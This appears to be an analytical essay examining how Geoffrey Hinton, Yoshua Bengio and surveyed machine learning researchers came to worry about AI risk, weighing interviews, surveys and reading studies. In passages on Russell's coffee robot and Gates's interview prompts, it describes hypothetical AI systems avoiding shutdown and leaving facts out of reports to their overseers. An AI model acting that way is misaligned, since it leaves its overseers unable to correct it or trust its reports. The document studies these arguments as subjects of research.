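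### Colleagues, age and Google

In interviews, Hinton has also mentioned people who may have influenced him. He told Lazarus that Ilya Sutskever, his former student and at that time OpenAI's chief scientist, was "quite concerned" and that they talked regularly. The two still had lunch occasionally in 2025. Hinton has also reportedly credited the work of Roger Grosse, a colleague at the University of Toronto, with convincing him that the risks from superintelligent AI are serious.

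Hinton did not mention either man when Lazarus and the 2025 podcast host asked what had changed. Cohen's and Pronin's experiments suggest that this omission is weak evidence about whether they influenced him. The dates don't settle the question either. Hinton had known Sutskever for many years, so the friendship alone cannot explain a change in early 2023. But Sutskever could have become more worried at about that time, or told him something new about what OpenAI's models could do.

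Hinton's reasons for leaving Google are a separate matter, and reports often run them together with his reasons for worrying. He gave Lazarus three:

- He was 75 and found technical work harder, because it meant remembering many fine details.
- He wanted to praise Google for behaving responsibly, and people would believe him more if he didn't work there.
- Anyone who works for an organisation censors themselves to some extent, and he wanted to say what he believed.

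None of these explains why he came to think AI was dangerous. Age might have made an unwelcome conclusion easier to accept, since he had less of a career left to lose, but it cannot explain a change within a few months. But the third reason makes his silence before May weaker evidence of his beliefs than an independent researcher's silence would be. Metz reports that he had signed neither of two open letters about AI that spring, and that he did not want to criticise Google or other companies publicly until he had resigned.

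Hinton corrected the *New York Times* report of his motives. A comment under a forum post by DM quotes his reply, which says he left Google so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company, not so that he could criticise it. According to Toronto Life's *Rage Against the Machine*, he decided that AI might be pushing humanity to the brink and then felt unable to carry on with his work. Most likely, he became worried, resigned partly to speak freely, and then disclosed the full extent of his worry.

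### How he has explained himself since

Hinton's December 2022 paper compared immortal digital models with low-power analog hardware to make the case for a new kind of computer. By November 2023, in the abstract for his Massachusetts Institute of Technology talk *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (Hinton, 2023), he was using the same comparison to ask whether digital minds would replace ours.

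His explanation has barely changed since then. In interviews in February and June 2026, he said the idea that had struck him was that digital intelligence is superior. This consistency could come from a good memory or from frequent repetition. The May 2023 interviews matter more because he gave them within months of the events and they already contain the argument.

Hinton has also said that he chooses what to tell the public. In June 2026 he told a podcast host that he believed AI systems were already conscious, according to the host's account in Big Technology's *Nobel Prize Winner Geoffrey Hinton on AI*. *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning*, a commentary on the interview, quotes him as saying he doesn't talk about this much because it "puts people off from the other safety messages". Nothing suggests that he has invented a reason for his worry. But someone who leaves out a sincere belief because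 it might weaken his warning could also leave out a sincere reason, such as a friend's opinion, if he thought it would persuade fewer people than an argument about copying weights.

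## Yoshua Bengio's explanation checked against dates

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Hinton and Yann LeCun. He came to worry about AI risk in the same few months as Hinton. Hinton mainly credits one insight from his research, whereas Bengio says an argument he had known for years became alarming once new AI systems convinced him that human-level AI might arrive soon.

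### The essay of August 2023

Bengio gave his fullest account in August 2023, in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. He used his own change of mind to explore why leading researchers disagree so strongly about the danger. He writes that for most of his career he gave little thought to harmful uses of AI because his results seemed so far from human abilities.

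In an interview that autumn, Obsolete's *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are “Playing Dice with Humanity’s Future”*, Bengio described the early influence of David Krueger, whose master's degree he had supervised about a decade before. Krueger was already very concerned about AI wiping out humanity, but Bengio paid little attention because he thought the danger was far away and the benefits would come first. He thanks Krueger in the essay's acknowledgements but leaves him out of the story, much as participants in Cohen's and Pronin's experiments left other people out of their own accounts.

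In 2019 Bengio read a draft of *Human Compatible*, in which the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that people could lose control of machines more powerful than themselves. Bengio writes that he understood the argument "intellectually" but had not digested what it meant for him and his career. He still thought AI research was on a good course and human-level AI was decades to centuries away.

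When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two its command of language had increasingly impressed him. GPT-4 followed in March 2023, and he saw clear progress in deliberate reasoning, the ability he had been trying for years to give neural networks. He thought OpenAI had probably made no fundamental changes and had only used more computing power and more or better data. He had also spent over two years on a new training method that might close the remaining gap. He cut his estimate of the time to human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence.

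Bengio signed a letter on 29 March 2023 asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, according to *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023), an announcement from Mila, the institute he founded. The essay describes a concern that grew gradually through that winter and spring. He saw that people with bad intentions could cheaply turn a harmless-looking model into a dangerous one, then read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

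Russell's book had begun to show Bengio that control was a hard problem, and his new forecast left little time to solve it. He told Obsolete that these parts combined "like, one plus one equals two". On this account, he had already met the argument when the new models triggered his worry.

### What he said before ChatGPT

Bengio was already well known in the 2010s, so his memory can be compared with a public record. In *Will Machines Eliminate Us?* (January 2016), Knight asked him about AI that improves itself and becomes hard to control. Bengio replied that researchers didn't build AI that way and that their machines were "dumb". He was more worried about misuse, such as military uses and manipulative advertising. The New York Times' *He Helped Create A.I. Now, He Worries About ‘Killer Robots.’* (March 2019) quoted him calling the "Terminator scenario", in which a machine turns on its creator,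 "ridiculous". He reasoned that machines have no egos or human feelings.

By that autumn, Bengio was taking Russell's argument seriously in public. Russell's research centre, CHAI, announced the book's publication on 8 October. The announcement, *Human Compatible Out In Stores* (2019), includes an endorsement in which Bengio called machines that do what we ask but not what we intend "a fundamental challenge for humanity".

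At about the same time, Bengio took part in a Facebook discussion that a forum post preserves as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Instrumental convergence is the idea, which Hinton also relies on, that power helps with almost any goal. LeCun had shared an article he wrote with the neuroscientist Tony Zador, arguing that intelligence alone doesn't produce a drive to dominate. Russell answered with the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. If a person might switch it off, and it can switch that person off first, it will, without any feelings about power. LeCun replied that only very stupid people would build such a machine without safeguards.

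Bengio asked LeCun to respond to Russell's point, then summed up both sides. He wrote that it wasn't clear we could solve the problem, though it seemed reasonable to think we would. He suggested that perhaps LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9% chance of a solution when the stakes were existential, and Russell was not. He added that such machines were "not for tomorrow". That October he told BBC News, for *Why Terminator*, that we were very far from superintelligent AI and that there might be fundamental obstacles to getting much beyond human intelligence.

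These records support Bengio's main claim. Three years before ChatGPT, he accepted that Russell's problem was real but said that one reason not to be alarmed was that it was far off. Russell's book may also have changed Bengio's reasoning. In March 2019 he had dismissed the takeover scenario because machines lack human feelings, and Russell argues that the danger doesn't depend on feelings. But a robot from a Hollywood film is easier to dismiss than Russell's coffee machine, so Bengio could have rejected the film scenario and accepted Russell's all along.

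Bengio misremembered when he first thought of one of the risks. He told Obsolete that he had realised only recently that, even if researchers learned to build safe AI, somebody could still choose to build it unsafely. But in the 2019 debate he had asked how anyone could guarantee that no single person would unleash dangerous AI, even if researchers found ways to prevent machines from going rogue by accident. By 2023 the idea was at least four years old, and probably only its urgency was new.

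### What the old argument contributed

If the argument and the forecast were both necessary, Bengio should have worried about losing control of AI only when he accepted the one and had shortened the other. His public statements fill three of the four combinations:

| | Human-level AI seemed far away | Human-level AI seemed close |
|---|---|---|
| **Did not take the control argument seriously** | 2016: dismissed fears of a takeover | No record |
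| **Took the control argument seriously** | Late 2019: recommended Russell's book and continued his research | May 2023: warned about losing control of AI |

Bengio already knew the argument when he encountered the new models, so his case can't show whether the models alone would have alarmed him. Reading Russell did not change his research, and a sceptic could say that the argument had no effect for years and that GPT-4 alone caused his worry. But the argument seems to have affected what he thought other people should do, since in the 2019 debate he called for more research on teaching machines moral values and perhaps for public policies on AI. It may also have contributed to his later worry without having much visible effect until the new models appeared.

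Alternatively, the new models may have alarmed Bengio, and he may then have justified his alarm with a respectable argument he already knew. His first explanation gives this some support. In *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, written shortly after he signed the letter, he attributed his change of opinion to an "unexpected acceleration" and said he probably would not have signed a year earlier. He wrote mostly about disinformation, reckless competition between companies and the concentration of power. He mentioned autonomous systems that might deviate from human goals, but he described long-term risks as less tangible and distanced himself from much of what others had written about them. However, he was defending a letter about governance to the general public, and may have chosen the reasons that were easiest to accept.

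On 22 May, less than eight weeks after signing the letter, Bengio (2023) published *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, a formal case, with numbered hypotheses and claims, that a superintelligent AI could harm humanity while pursuing goals people had given it. The speed is unsurprising because he had summarised the same dispute in 2019. The dates fit best if the new models and the fear of misuse were enough to make him sign the letter, and the models and the old argument together made him fear that people would lose control of AI.

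Russell's book may not have been decisive, because Bengio had also heard the argument from Krueger and would have met it again in the safety literature he read that spring. He may have needed the argument to fear losing control, but not any particular source of it. He may not have needed it at all for his wider worry about catastrophe. He told Obsolete that the danger doesn't require "all the complicated arguments" about AI with the wrong goals, because some people want to create machines that are smarter than us and independent of us.

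LeCun seems a natural comparison because he met Russell's argument in the same discussion, rejected it, and later saw the same models. In a 2023 interview with The New Yorker Radio Hour, Bengio named LeCun as an expert whose view of the danger was the opposite of his and Hinton's. But LeCun had written in 2019 that, without the beginnings of a design for intelligent autonomous machines, the participants were "arguing about the sex of angels". If he still thought in 2023 that such machines were far off, he lacked both things that Bengio says changed his own mind, and we can't tell from LeCun's calm which of them matters. The argument seems to have been enough, without ChatGPT, to persuade Judea Pearl, another Turing Award winner. His 2019 endorsement of Russell's book says that it made him "a convert to Russell's concerns", although endorsements printed to sell a book tend to be generous.

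Better evidence would come from researchers who expect human-level AI soon but have never come across the control argument, or have rejected it. If they fear losing control of AI as much as Bengio does, the models alone can produce that fear. Bengio's emails and notes from December 2022 to March 2023 could show whether he worried first about control or about misuse. Interviewers could also ask him counterfactual questions like Graham and Coppock's: how worried he would be now if he had never come across the control argument, and how worried if he still thought human-level AI was 50 years away. His 2019 statements already suggest an answer to the second question.

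### Hinton's Cambridge talk

One reason Bengio gives in the August essay cannot have led him to sign the letter. After explaining his new forecast, he adds that the abilities of future systems matter as well as their timing, and that Hinton "nicely explained" this in a talk at Cambridge in May. Hinton argued that digital systems can share what they learn far faster than people can, and Bengio infers that AI built on the principles of human intelligence would automatically become superhuman. He describes signing the letter only in the next paragraph, so a reader could easily assume that Hinton's talk came first. The Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Two Paths to Intelligence* (2023) dates the talk to 25 May, eight weeks after the letter.

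Bengio had also made the argument himself in his article of 22 May, three days before the talk. He could have worked it out from facts that any specialist knew, or picked it up from Hinton's interviews in early May. Fortune (2023) reports that on 3 May he told the Associated Press he was "pretty much aligned" with Hinton's concerns. In late August he told TIME that he and Hinton had come to very similar conclusions "without talking to each other".

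The essay says only that Hinton explained the point well, not that his talk changed Bengio's mind. The digital argument itself may have strengthened Bengio's worry between the end of March and late May, because it directly answers a doubt he had in 2019, when he thought that something might stop AI from getting much beyond human intelligence. He didn't mention the argument in his post about the letter, but by 24 June he had listed it in his FAQ among the main points in favour of taking catastrophic risk seriously. It looks like a reason that he found after he had started to worry and that has since helped to support his belief.

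### His own motives

Bengio says he ignored the danger partly because he wanted to feel good about his work. In the August essay, he describes himself as "looking the other way" and says people find it painful to consider that they may have contributed to something very destructive. He mentions a 20-month-old grandchild he often thinks about, and says he can't ignore his empathy for the child. He also thinks biases most likely still affect his judgment.

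Some of these admissions make his account more reliable. He admits that Russell's book didn't change his course and that he at first tried to find fault with ChatGPT. Both details are specific and make his story less tidy, and the records from 2019 are consistent with the first. His admission that he is still biased is less useful because he doesn't say in which direction, so readers can't correct for it.

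In the essay Bengio treats his former self much as Gilbert and Mulkay's biochemists treated their rivals, explaining his old view largely by his need for a good self-image and his new one largely by what GPT-4 could do. A critic could reverse this and say that his old reasons for calm were sound and that fear for his grandchild overrode them. His need to feel good about his work could also now favour worry, since it would be painful to learn, after years of warning the public, that the danger was imaginary. But Bengio wrote in June 2023 that he would "really like to be convinced that we need not worry".

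Bengio may also be too hard on himself and exaggerate how much he has changed. He writes that it had never crossed his mind that some knowledge might be dangerous or that some code should not be in everyone's hands. Yet in 2019 he publicly worried about a single reckless person with powerful AI, recommended Russell's book and pressed LeCun to answer Russell.

Press reports aren't a perfect check on his memory either. He opens the essay by denying that he ever told the BBC or anyone else that he felt "lost" over his life's work, as a BBC headline said that May. Fortune (2023), citing the same BBC interview, quotes him as saying "You could say I feel lost." He may have forgotten saying it, the quotation may be wrong, or he may have objected only to the headline's phrase about his life's work. TIME corrected its profile of him, which had dated his first public warning to May instead of March.

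### How the story has changed

In every version of his account, Bengio says that ChatGPT surprised him and that he shortened his forecast, but the earlier forecast he describes varies. In 2023 he told The New Yorker Radio Hour that most AI researchers had expected human-level AI in perhaps 50 years. That July he told the US Senate that researchers had thought it "decades or even centuries away" (Bengio 2023, *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*), and in the autumn he agreed when an interviewer put Bengio's own earlier range at 20 to 100 years. His statements from 2016 and 2019 confirm that he thought human-level AI was far off, but they give no number, so the size of the change rests on his memory.

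Bengio names his older influences, Russell and Krueger, in some accounts but not others. On ACM ByteCast (2024) he mentioned neither and talked about his surprise that AI had mastered language, which he had expected to take at least ten years. He said that Hinton had been surprised by ChatGPT too, although Hinton's comments in January 2023 suggest otherwise. In his TED talk *The Catastrophic Risks of AI*, Bengio (2025) described trying ChatGPT one afternoon in January 2023 while his grandson Clarence played beside him. The dates are consistent, since a child of 20 months in August 2023 would have been about 13 months old that January. But someone who heard only this version would think that ChatGPT alone had changed his mind. In April 2026 he named both Russell and Krueger to the podcast host Rob Wiblin, so he had probably left them out of the earlier versions for brevity.

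In the August 2023 essay, Bengio gives his own research on reasoning as part of why he shortened his forecast, but he doesn't mention it when he explains his change of mind on ByteCast, at TED or to Wiblin. Like Hinton's analog research, it is an unexpected reason, and it deserves more weight than the familiar story about ChatGPT, which he repeated in later accounts.

He has also changed his explanation of why he was once so dismissive. In 2019, a New York Times profile reported his reason as being that machines have no egos. When Wiblin later brought up the word "ridiculous", Bengio said he had partly been thinking of the film's time travel, but had mainly been "hiding behind the belief" that the danger was far in the future. In the 2019 profile, he also said that he was good at reasoning but didn't have a good memory.

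Emotion has become more important in Bengio's account. In 2023 he said his feelings for his grandchild kept him from dismissing the danger. By 2026 he told Wiblin that reason alone is too weak to overcome an emotion like the wish to feel good about one's work, and that love of his children had given him the opposing emotion he needed. He may now understand better what happened, or he may have gradually come to believe a better story. Love for his children can't explain the timing, because he already had two grown children in 2019, when he endorsed Russell's book and went on with his research. If love for his family mattered, it was another condition already in place, and something else had to change before it could have this effect.

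## Interviews with machine learning researchers and what they reported afterwards

We can check Hinton's and Bengio's accounts because both men were famous before they began to worry. Most machine learning researchers have never spoken publicly about AI risk, so what we know about their reasons comes from asking them. In early 2022, about nine months before ChatGPT, Vael Gates, a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, explained the arguments for AI risk to 97 AI researchers. Five to six months later, Gates asked most of them whether the conversation had any lasting effect.

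### The interviews

*Interviews*, the project's website, describes 92 of the 97 as a random selection from researchers who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, in 2021. The other five came from outside recommendations. Gates chose at random whom to email, but recalled in a forum comment that usually fewer than 5% replied, and that this favoured friendly, sociable people who had time to spare, liked talking about their work or wanted the payment. The emails asked for views on the future of AI and did not mention AI safety, so people already interested in AI safety had little extra reason to reply. Most of the 97 were early in their careers. Their median age was about 30, and 38 were doctoral students.

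The conversations took place over Zoom and lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Gates described recent progress in AI and asked whether, and when, AI would be able to do every current human job. Gates then asked what the researcher thought of two arguments, using the example of an AI that runs a company:

- **The alignment problem.** The owners tell the AI to maximise profit without exploiting people or running out of money. Nobody knows how to turn such wishes into a precise mathematical goal, so a highly intelligent system will not do exactly what its designers intended, and this is dangerous.
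- **Instrumental incentives.** The AI notices that its plans fail when people shut it down. If it needs their approval and they want a one-page memo, it can leave out the facts that might make them refuse. Like Russell's coffee robot, it has a reason to avoid being shut down.

A second person did most of the work of sorting the answers into categories, and Gates made occasional corrections. Nobody checked all of this sorting. Many researchers also argued on both sides during the conversation:

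| Argument | Gave an answer | Accepted it at some point | Rejected it at some point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment problem | 95 | 55 | 58 |
| Instrumental incentives | 91 | 55 | 51 |

The published analysis counts everyone in the third column as accepting the argument, or 58% for the first argument and 60% for the second. But the columns overlap, so at least 18 people both accepted and rejected the first argument, and at least 15 did the same with the second. If we leave out everyone who also rejected the argument, at most 39% accepted the first and 44% the second. A researcher who took both sides within an hour may have had no settled view to remember half a year later.

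Accepting an argument also did not always lead to worry. Three quarters of the researchers said at some point that such general AI would eventually arrive, but only about a third of those expected it within 50 years. Seventeen of the 97 said they were more worried about people misusing AI. Researchers who accepted the arguments but thought such AI was far off held roughly the view Bengio held in 2019. If some of them began to worry in 2023 and now credit ChatGPT, the transcripts could show that they had already accepted half of the case for worrying.

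### The follow-up

On 29 July 2022 Gates emailed 86 of the researchers. The other 11 had already agreed to let Gates publish their anonymised transcripts. The email asked the 86 for the same permission and then put two more yes/no questions:

- "Did the interview have a lasting effect on your beliefs?" Of the 82 people who replied, 42 (51%) said yes.
- "Did the interview cause you to take any new actions in your work?" Twelve (15%) said yes.

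Gates's response rate of 95% is excellent. Arkose heard back from only about half of the professionals it called, and those who didn't reply may have been less impressed. Gates's result doesn't have that weakness, but it describes only researchers who agree to be interviewed.

The 51% is much harder to interpret. Gates did not measure how worried the researchers were before the interview, so nobody can compare their beliefs before and after. There was also no comparison group, and other events between March and July 2022 could have changed the researchers' views. Google announced PaLM in April, for example, and a researcher impressed by it might have mistaken the interview for the start of a change that would have happened anyway.

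The question also names a cause and asks for a yes or no, so it could lead to the response substitution that Graham and Coppock described. Someone who enjoyed the conversation could say yes to mean it was interesting.

The researchers reported to the interviewer, who had paid them and spent up to an hour with them. In *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, Gates, the interviewer, thought that the relationship between interviewer and researcher substantially affects how open the researcher is to discussion, separately from how persuasive the arguments are. Gates thought that being friendly, knowing the arguments well and having a post at Stanford had probably helped. These qualities would also make it awkward for a researcher to say that the conversation had made no difference. Because Gates conducted all the interviews, there is no way to separate the effect of the arguments from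 the effect of the interviewer.

A researcher could accurately report that the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs without having been convinced. They might have learned that a field called AI alignment exists, or become surer that its arguments are wrong. Of the 47 people in the follow-up who had accepted the alignment argument at some point, 45% reported a lasting effect, compared with 60% of the other 35. For the argument about instrumental incentives, the figures were 54% among those who had accepted it and 47% among the others. All these differences are small enough to be chance.

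The question about new actions is more concrete, so people should be less likely to answer it out of politeness, but the answers are puzzling too. Of the 13 people who said during the interviews that they might be interested in working on alignment, 11 answered the follow-up, and none of them reported a new action. All 12 people who did report one had either said they weren't interested or had not been part of that discussion. Almost all of the 12 had never heard of AI alignment before, so the interview may have mattered most to people who were new to the subject. We don't know what the 12 did, and a new action might be as small as mentioning the subject to a colleague.

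### How a small effect would look

Suppose that the interview really had a lasting effect on a share t of the researchers. People in this group say yes with probability s, and everyone else says yes with probability f, out of politeness or because they read the question loosely. The share of yes answers is then

t × s + (1 − t) × f.

Setting this equal to 0.51 and solving for t gives

t = (0.51 − f) / (s − f).

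If s is 0.9, the true share depends almost entirely on how often unaffected people say yes:

| Unaffected people who say yes (f) | Share really affected (t) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 51% |
| 25% | 40% |
| 37% | 26% |
| 50% | 3% |

One result suggests that researchers who were unaffected by the interviews may often have reported a lasting effect anyway. In the later interviews, Gates asked researchers whether they had changed their mind about anything during the conversation. Of the 19 who said no and later answered the follow-up, 7 (37%) reported a lasting effect on their beliefs. Some of them may have been persuaded when they thought about the arguments afterwards. But if all 7 were unaffected and answered generously, and other unaffected people did so at the same rate, the interview had a lasting effect on about a quarter of the researchers rather than half.

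During the interviews, 24 of the 58 people with a recorded answer said they had changed their mind, but Gates tended not to ask researchers who seemed frustrated or unlikely to have done so. Those who said yes were much more likely to report a lasting effect later. Gates took this as a sign that the question is meaningful when asked in conversation. That may be right, but a person who tends to please the interviewer would say yes both times.

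The average effect could be small even if a large share of researchers reported one. A researcher whose estimate of the danger rose from 2% to 3% can truthfully report a lasting effect. If that happened to half of the group, the average rise would be half a percentage point.

The researchers who said no provide better evidence, because politeness can't explain their answers. Almost half of all the researchers told a friendly interviewer that an hour of argument had no lasting effect on them. Some of them may have absorbed an idea and forgotten where it came from, as the students who discussed busing did.

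A better follow-up would have needed more preparation:

1. Before the interview, researchers fill in a short questionnaire about AI. One question asks how likely they think it is that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe, and others cover different subjects so that the purpose isn't obvious.
2. A random half then hear the arguments for AI risk. The others have an equally long and friendly conversation about, say, AI in medicine.
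3. Six months later, somebody other than the interviewer sends everyone the same questionnaire, using codes instead of names.
4. Researchers whose answers have changed explain why in their own words before anyone mentions the interview. They then estimate how worried they would be if it had never taken place.

With 97 people, even this design could detect only a fairly large effect. If answers on a five-point scale typically vary by about 1.2 points, as they did in a later survey of AI experts, two groups of 48 would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.7 points. The earlier answers would make the comparison more sensitive, so they would be worth collecting even without a comparison group.

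### Liking a text and being persuaded by it

Unlike the follow-up, Gates and Burns's study of introductory readings compares several texts carefully but doesn't measure change. The 28 researchers rated eight texts and talks from 1 to 7 on how much they liked them, how much they agreed with them and how informative they found them. Gates ranked *More Is Different for AI*, a series of posts by the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, first overall. Gates's own talk about the interviews came second, followed by an essay by the language researcher Sam Bowman. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's talk on AI systems that seek power came last, just below an essay by Ajeya Cotra. Gates noted that people already worried about AI risk tend to like both Carlsmith's talk and Cotra's essay, and that texts they like may not work well for machine learning researchers.

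The preference for texts by machine learning researchers suggests that an author's standing in the field matters, and a recurring criticism in the comments was that people wanted to hear from AI researchers. But Paul Christiano, a well-known machine learning researcher, came sixth, below Stuart Russell in the middle of the list, and Gates, who is not an AI researcher, came second. In *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling*, Gates accepted that participants probably knew who had given the talk, since Gates's name appeared throughout the survey and they had not yet been paid. Gates doubted that this mattered much, because participants criticised the texts freely in their written answers.

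The texts also differed in what they claimed. One commenter pointed out that Steinhardt's posts hardly mention AI risk until the last of the four, and that an article on another subject could have won. Steinhardt mostly argues that AI systems change in unexpected ways as they grow, which many researchers already believed. Someone may therefore give Steinhardt a 7 for agreement without becoming more worried, or give Carlsmith a 3 because they dislike the philosophical style and disagree with most of the talk, yet raise their estimate of the danger from 1% to 5%. Another commenter guessed that a typical researcher would read Steinhardt and carry on as before, while one who watched Gates's talk would at least learn that alignment was a real field of research, but nobody tested this.

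The same commenters suggested asking readers how much each text had changed their mind. That would address the right question, but the answers would depend on how well readers could judge their own change. Severin Field measured change more directly in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, by surveying people before and after they read a text. Field emailed the survey to 1,090 people, and 111 took part. They rated their agreement, from 1 to 5, with nine statements based on objections that came up in Gates's interviews, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". They then read one of four randomly assigned short texts and rated the statements again. Three of the texts warned about advanced technology: an essay by Russell, an older warning by the computer scientist Bill Joy, and part of a vivid forecast by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold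 Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a news article about preventing misuse of AI, which mentioned neither human-level AI nor extinction.

Participants found Russell's essay the most convincing, but after reading, their answers moved only slightly towards concern. Neither this shift nor the differences between the texts were statistically significant. Field suggests that the experts hold firm worldviews and are slow to revise them. But people took only a few minutes to read a text, and only 87 of the 111 reached the final third of the survey, leaving about 22 readers per text. An effect of a few tenths of a point would have been easy to miss. People may also repeat a rating they have just given in order to be consistent.

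In Gates's interviews, 51% of researchers said yes when asked whether the conversation had affected them. Field compared researchers' answers before and after reading and found almost no change. An hour's conversation with someone who replies to objections may well be more persuasive than five minutes of reading, as the experiments with AI dialogues on conspiracy theories suggest. But part of the gap may come from how each study measured the effect, and nobody has used both measures on the same researchers.

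### Whether familiarity leads to concern

Field's survey also tested how much the experts knew about AI safety. Many knew little. On a five-point scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well", 63% chose one of the bottom two answers for instrumental convergence, the subject of Bengio's 2019 debate with LeCun. The figure was 58% for scalable oversight, which means methods of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Only 21% knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well. (The paper's abstract wrongly describes them as the only ones who had heard of it.)

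People who knew terms such as scalable oversight tended to be less dismissive of AI risk. Only 15% of those familiar with scalable oversight agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", against 41% of the others. Field concludes that some scepticism may come more from not having read the literature than from disagreeing with it. If so, outreach groups should mainly explain the basic ideas, and a researcher who became worried and says "I simply hadn't come across the arguments" is probably right.

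Researchers who knew about instrumental convergence were somewhat less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. Knowing the term was almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.09) to agreeing that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, a statement that 77% of the sample accepted.

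Most participants barely knew the phrase "instrumental convergence", but 51% agreed that advanced AI systems will develop drives towards self-preservation and control. Some may have come across the idea under another name or in a film, so not knowing the term doesn't show that the idea was new to them.

Causation could also run the other way, because people who worry about AI risk read about it. About ten participants were professional safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship in AI safety. On average, they rated the statement that risks are overstated 1.57 out of 5, compared with 3.27 for academics. The safety researchers also knew the safety terms much better. This group could account for much of the correlation, and many of them presumably became interested in the danger before they learned the vocabulary. Something else, such as a worried friend or a job in a particular laboratory,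 could also make a researcher both more familiar with the arguments and more concerned.

Everyone Gates interviewed heard the alignment argument, including those who had never come across it. About 39 of the researchers had already heard of AI alignment, and roughly 64% of them accepted the argument at some point. Of the 57 or so who hadn't, 30 (53%) accepted it too. The 11-point gap could be chance in a sample of this size. So ignorance of the argument doesn't seem to have been what kept most of the unfamiliar researchers from accepting it, since about half accepted it on first hearing and the rest had objections. Common objections were that engineers would solve the problem during normal development or catch it in testing.

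Whether the researchers expected human-level AI at all mattered at least as much. Those who thought it would never arrive were less likely to accept either argument. Familiarity may therefore be a background condition, as Russell's book seems to have been for Bengio.

Separating these possibilities would take at least two surveys of the same people. If familiarity leads to concern, researchers who know the arguments at the first survey should be more worried at the second than colleagues who started out equally worried but didn't know them. If concern leads to familiarity, researchers who start out more worried should learn more of the vocabulary between surveys. Field surveyed each person only once, except for questions asked a few minutes apart, before and after the reading.

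### Researchers at AI companies and at universities

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 about AI systems that could do AI research and so speed up their own improvement. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. This 80% can't be generalised to the whole profession, because the 25 came from 182 people invited, many of whom the team found through papers and workshops on the subject or through personal contacts.

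The interviewees also heard at the start that Bengio's former student David Krueger was supervising the research, and people who knew his views may have been more willing to express worry.

The interviews are more useful for what researchers said about why their colleagues disagree. Those at AI companies mostly saw a clear path to AI that can do AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. The participants offered four explanations:

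| Explanation | What it would predict about someone who joins an AI company |
|---|---|
| Company researchers see rapid progress at first hand | Their concern rises after they start using the newest models |
| Colleagues and managers make it normal or risky to raise the subject | Their concern, or their willingness to voice it, follows the mood of their new team |
| People who already believe in advanced AI join companies | Their concern was already high before they joined |
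| Companies gain from exaggerating what their systems can do | They make bolder claims in public than in anonymous interviews |

One former company researcher said that colleagues had watched one sceptical argument after another turn out to be false. A doctoral student said that academics who raise the subject risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A professor who saw no obstacle to automating research attributed academic scepticism to a culture in which people who don't criticise seem ignorant. These researchers attributed their own view to evidence and the opposing view to social pressure, as Gilbert and Mulkay's biochemists did. But Field and colleagues did not count how often participants did this, and several participants pointed out influences on their own side, such as the tendency of strong believers to join AI companies.

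A single round of interviews can't show which explanation is right, because it has no record of what people thought before they took their present jobs. Only four participants had left a leading AI company, too few to show what happens to people's views when they move. Gates's transcripts could help, because they record what 97 researchers thought before ChatGPT, and some of those researchers have probably joined AI companies since. If Gates still has their contact details, an interviewer could ask them what they remember thinking in early 2022 and compare their answers with the transcripts.

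## Surveys over time and waves of public warnings

Gates and Field each questioned researchers once, or twice within a few months or minutes, but other records cover years. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has put the same questions to large samples of AI researchers since 2016, and researchers have signed letters and posted warnings on known dates. These records don't show why a particular researcher changed their mind. But if ChatGPT made thousands of researchers worry about AI risk, surveys from before and after its release should differ. If researchers mostly began to say publicly what they already believed, survey answers should stay much the same while public warnings multiply.

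### What each cause should leave in the record

A capability shock reaches everyone in the field at about the same time, so anonymous forecasts should shift within months of a release, even among researchers with no worried colleagues. A social cue should make public statements cluster in the days after a respected person speaks, and can do so without changing anyone's private beliefs. An argument should change people's minds when they encounter it, and because they do so in different years, the average view should shift gradually. A messenger effect leaves no pattern in the dates, and a survey could detect it only by recording who had told each person what.

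Shocks and arguments also tend to affect different parts of Bengio's formula. A startling new model mainly changes forecasts of when people will know how to build superhuman AI, while an argument about AI systems with the wrong goals changes estimates of what would happen if they built it.

The patterns are harder to tell apart when newspapers take up an argument, since thousands of people may then encounter it in the same week. In spring 2023 many researchers read about AI risk in the press soon after trying GPT-4, often in an article about Hinton, so they encountered the argument, the shock of GPT-4, the social cue and the messenger at about the same time.

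### Forecasts before and after ChatGPT

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes two AI Impacts surveys, one before and one after ChatGPT's release. The first ran from 12 June to 3 August 2022 and had 738 respondents, all recent authors at the NeurIPS and ICML conferences. The second ran from 5 to 24 October 2023, ten months after ChatGPT's release and about seven after GPT-4's, and had 2,778 respondents from six publication venues. In the second survey, respondents from NeurIPS and ICML gave very similar answers to the full sample, so the wider invitation probably explains little of the change between surveys.

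Respondents forecast when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They also estimated how likely such AI was to have an extremely bad outcome for humanity, such as extinction. A smaller survey in 2016 included the same questions.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year by which human-level AI has a 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Median probability of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
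| Mean probability of an extremely bad outcome | not reported | 14% | 9% |
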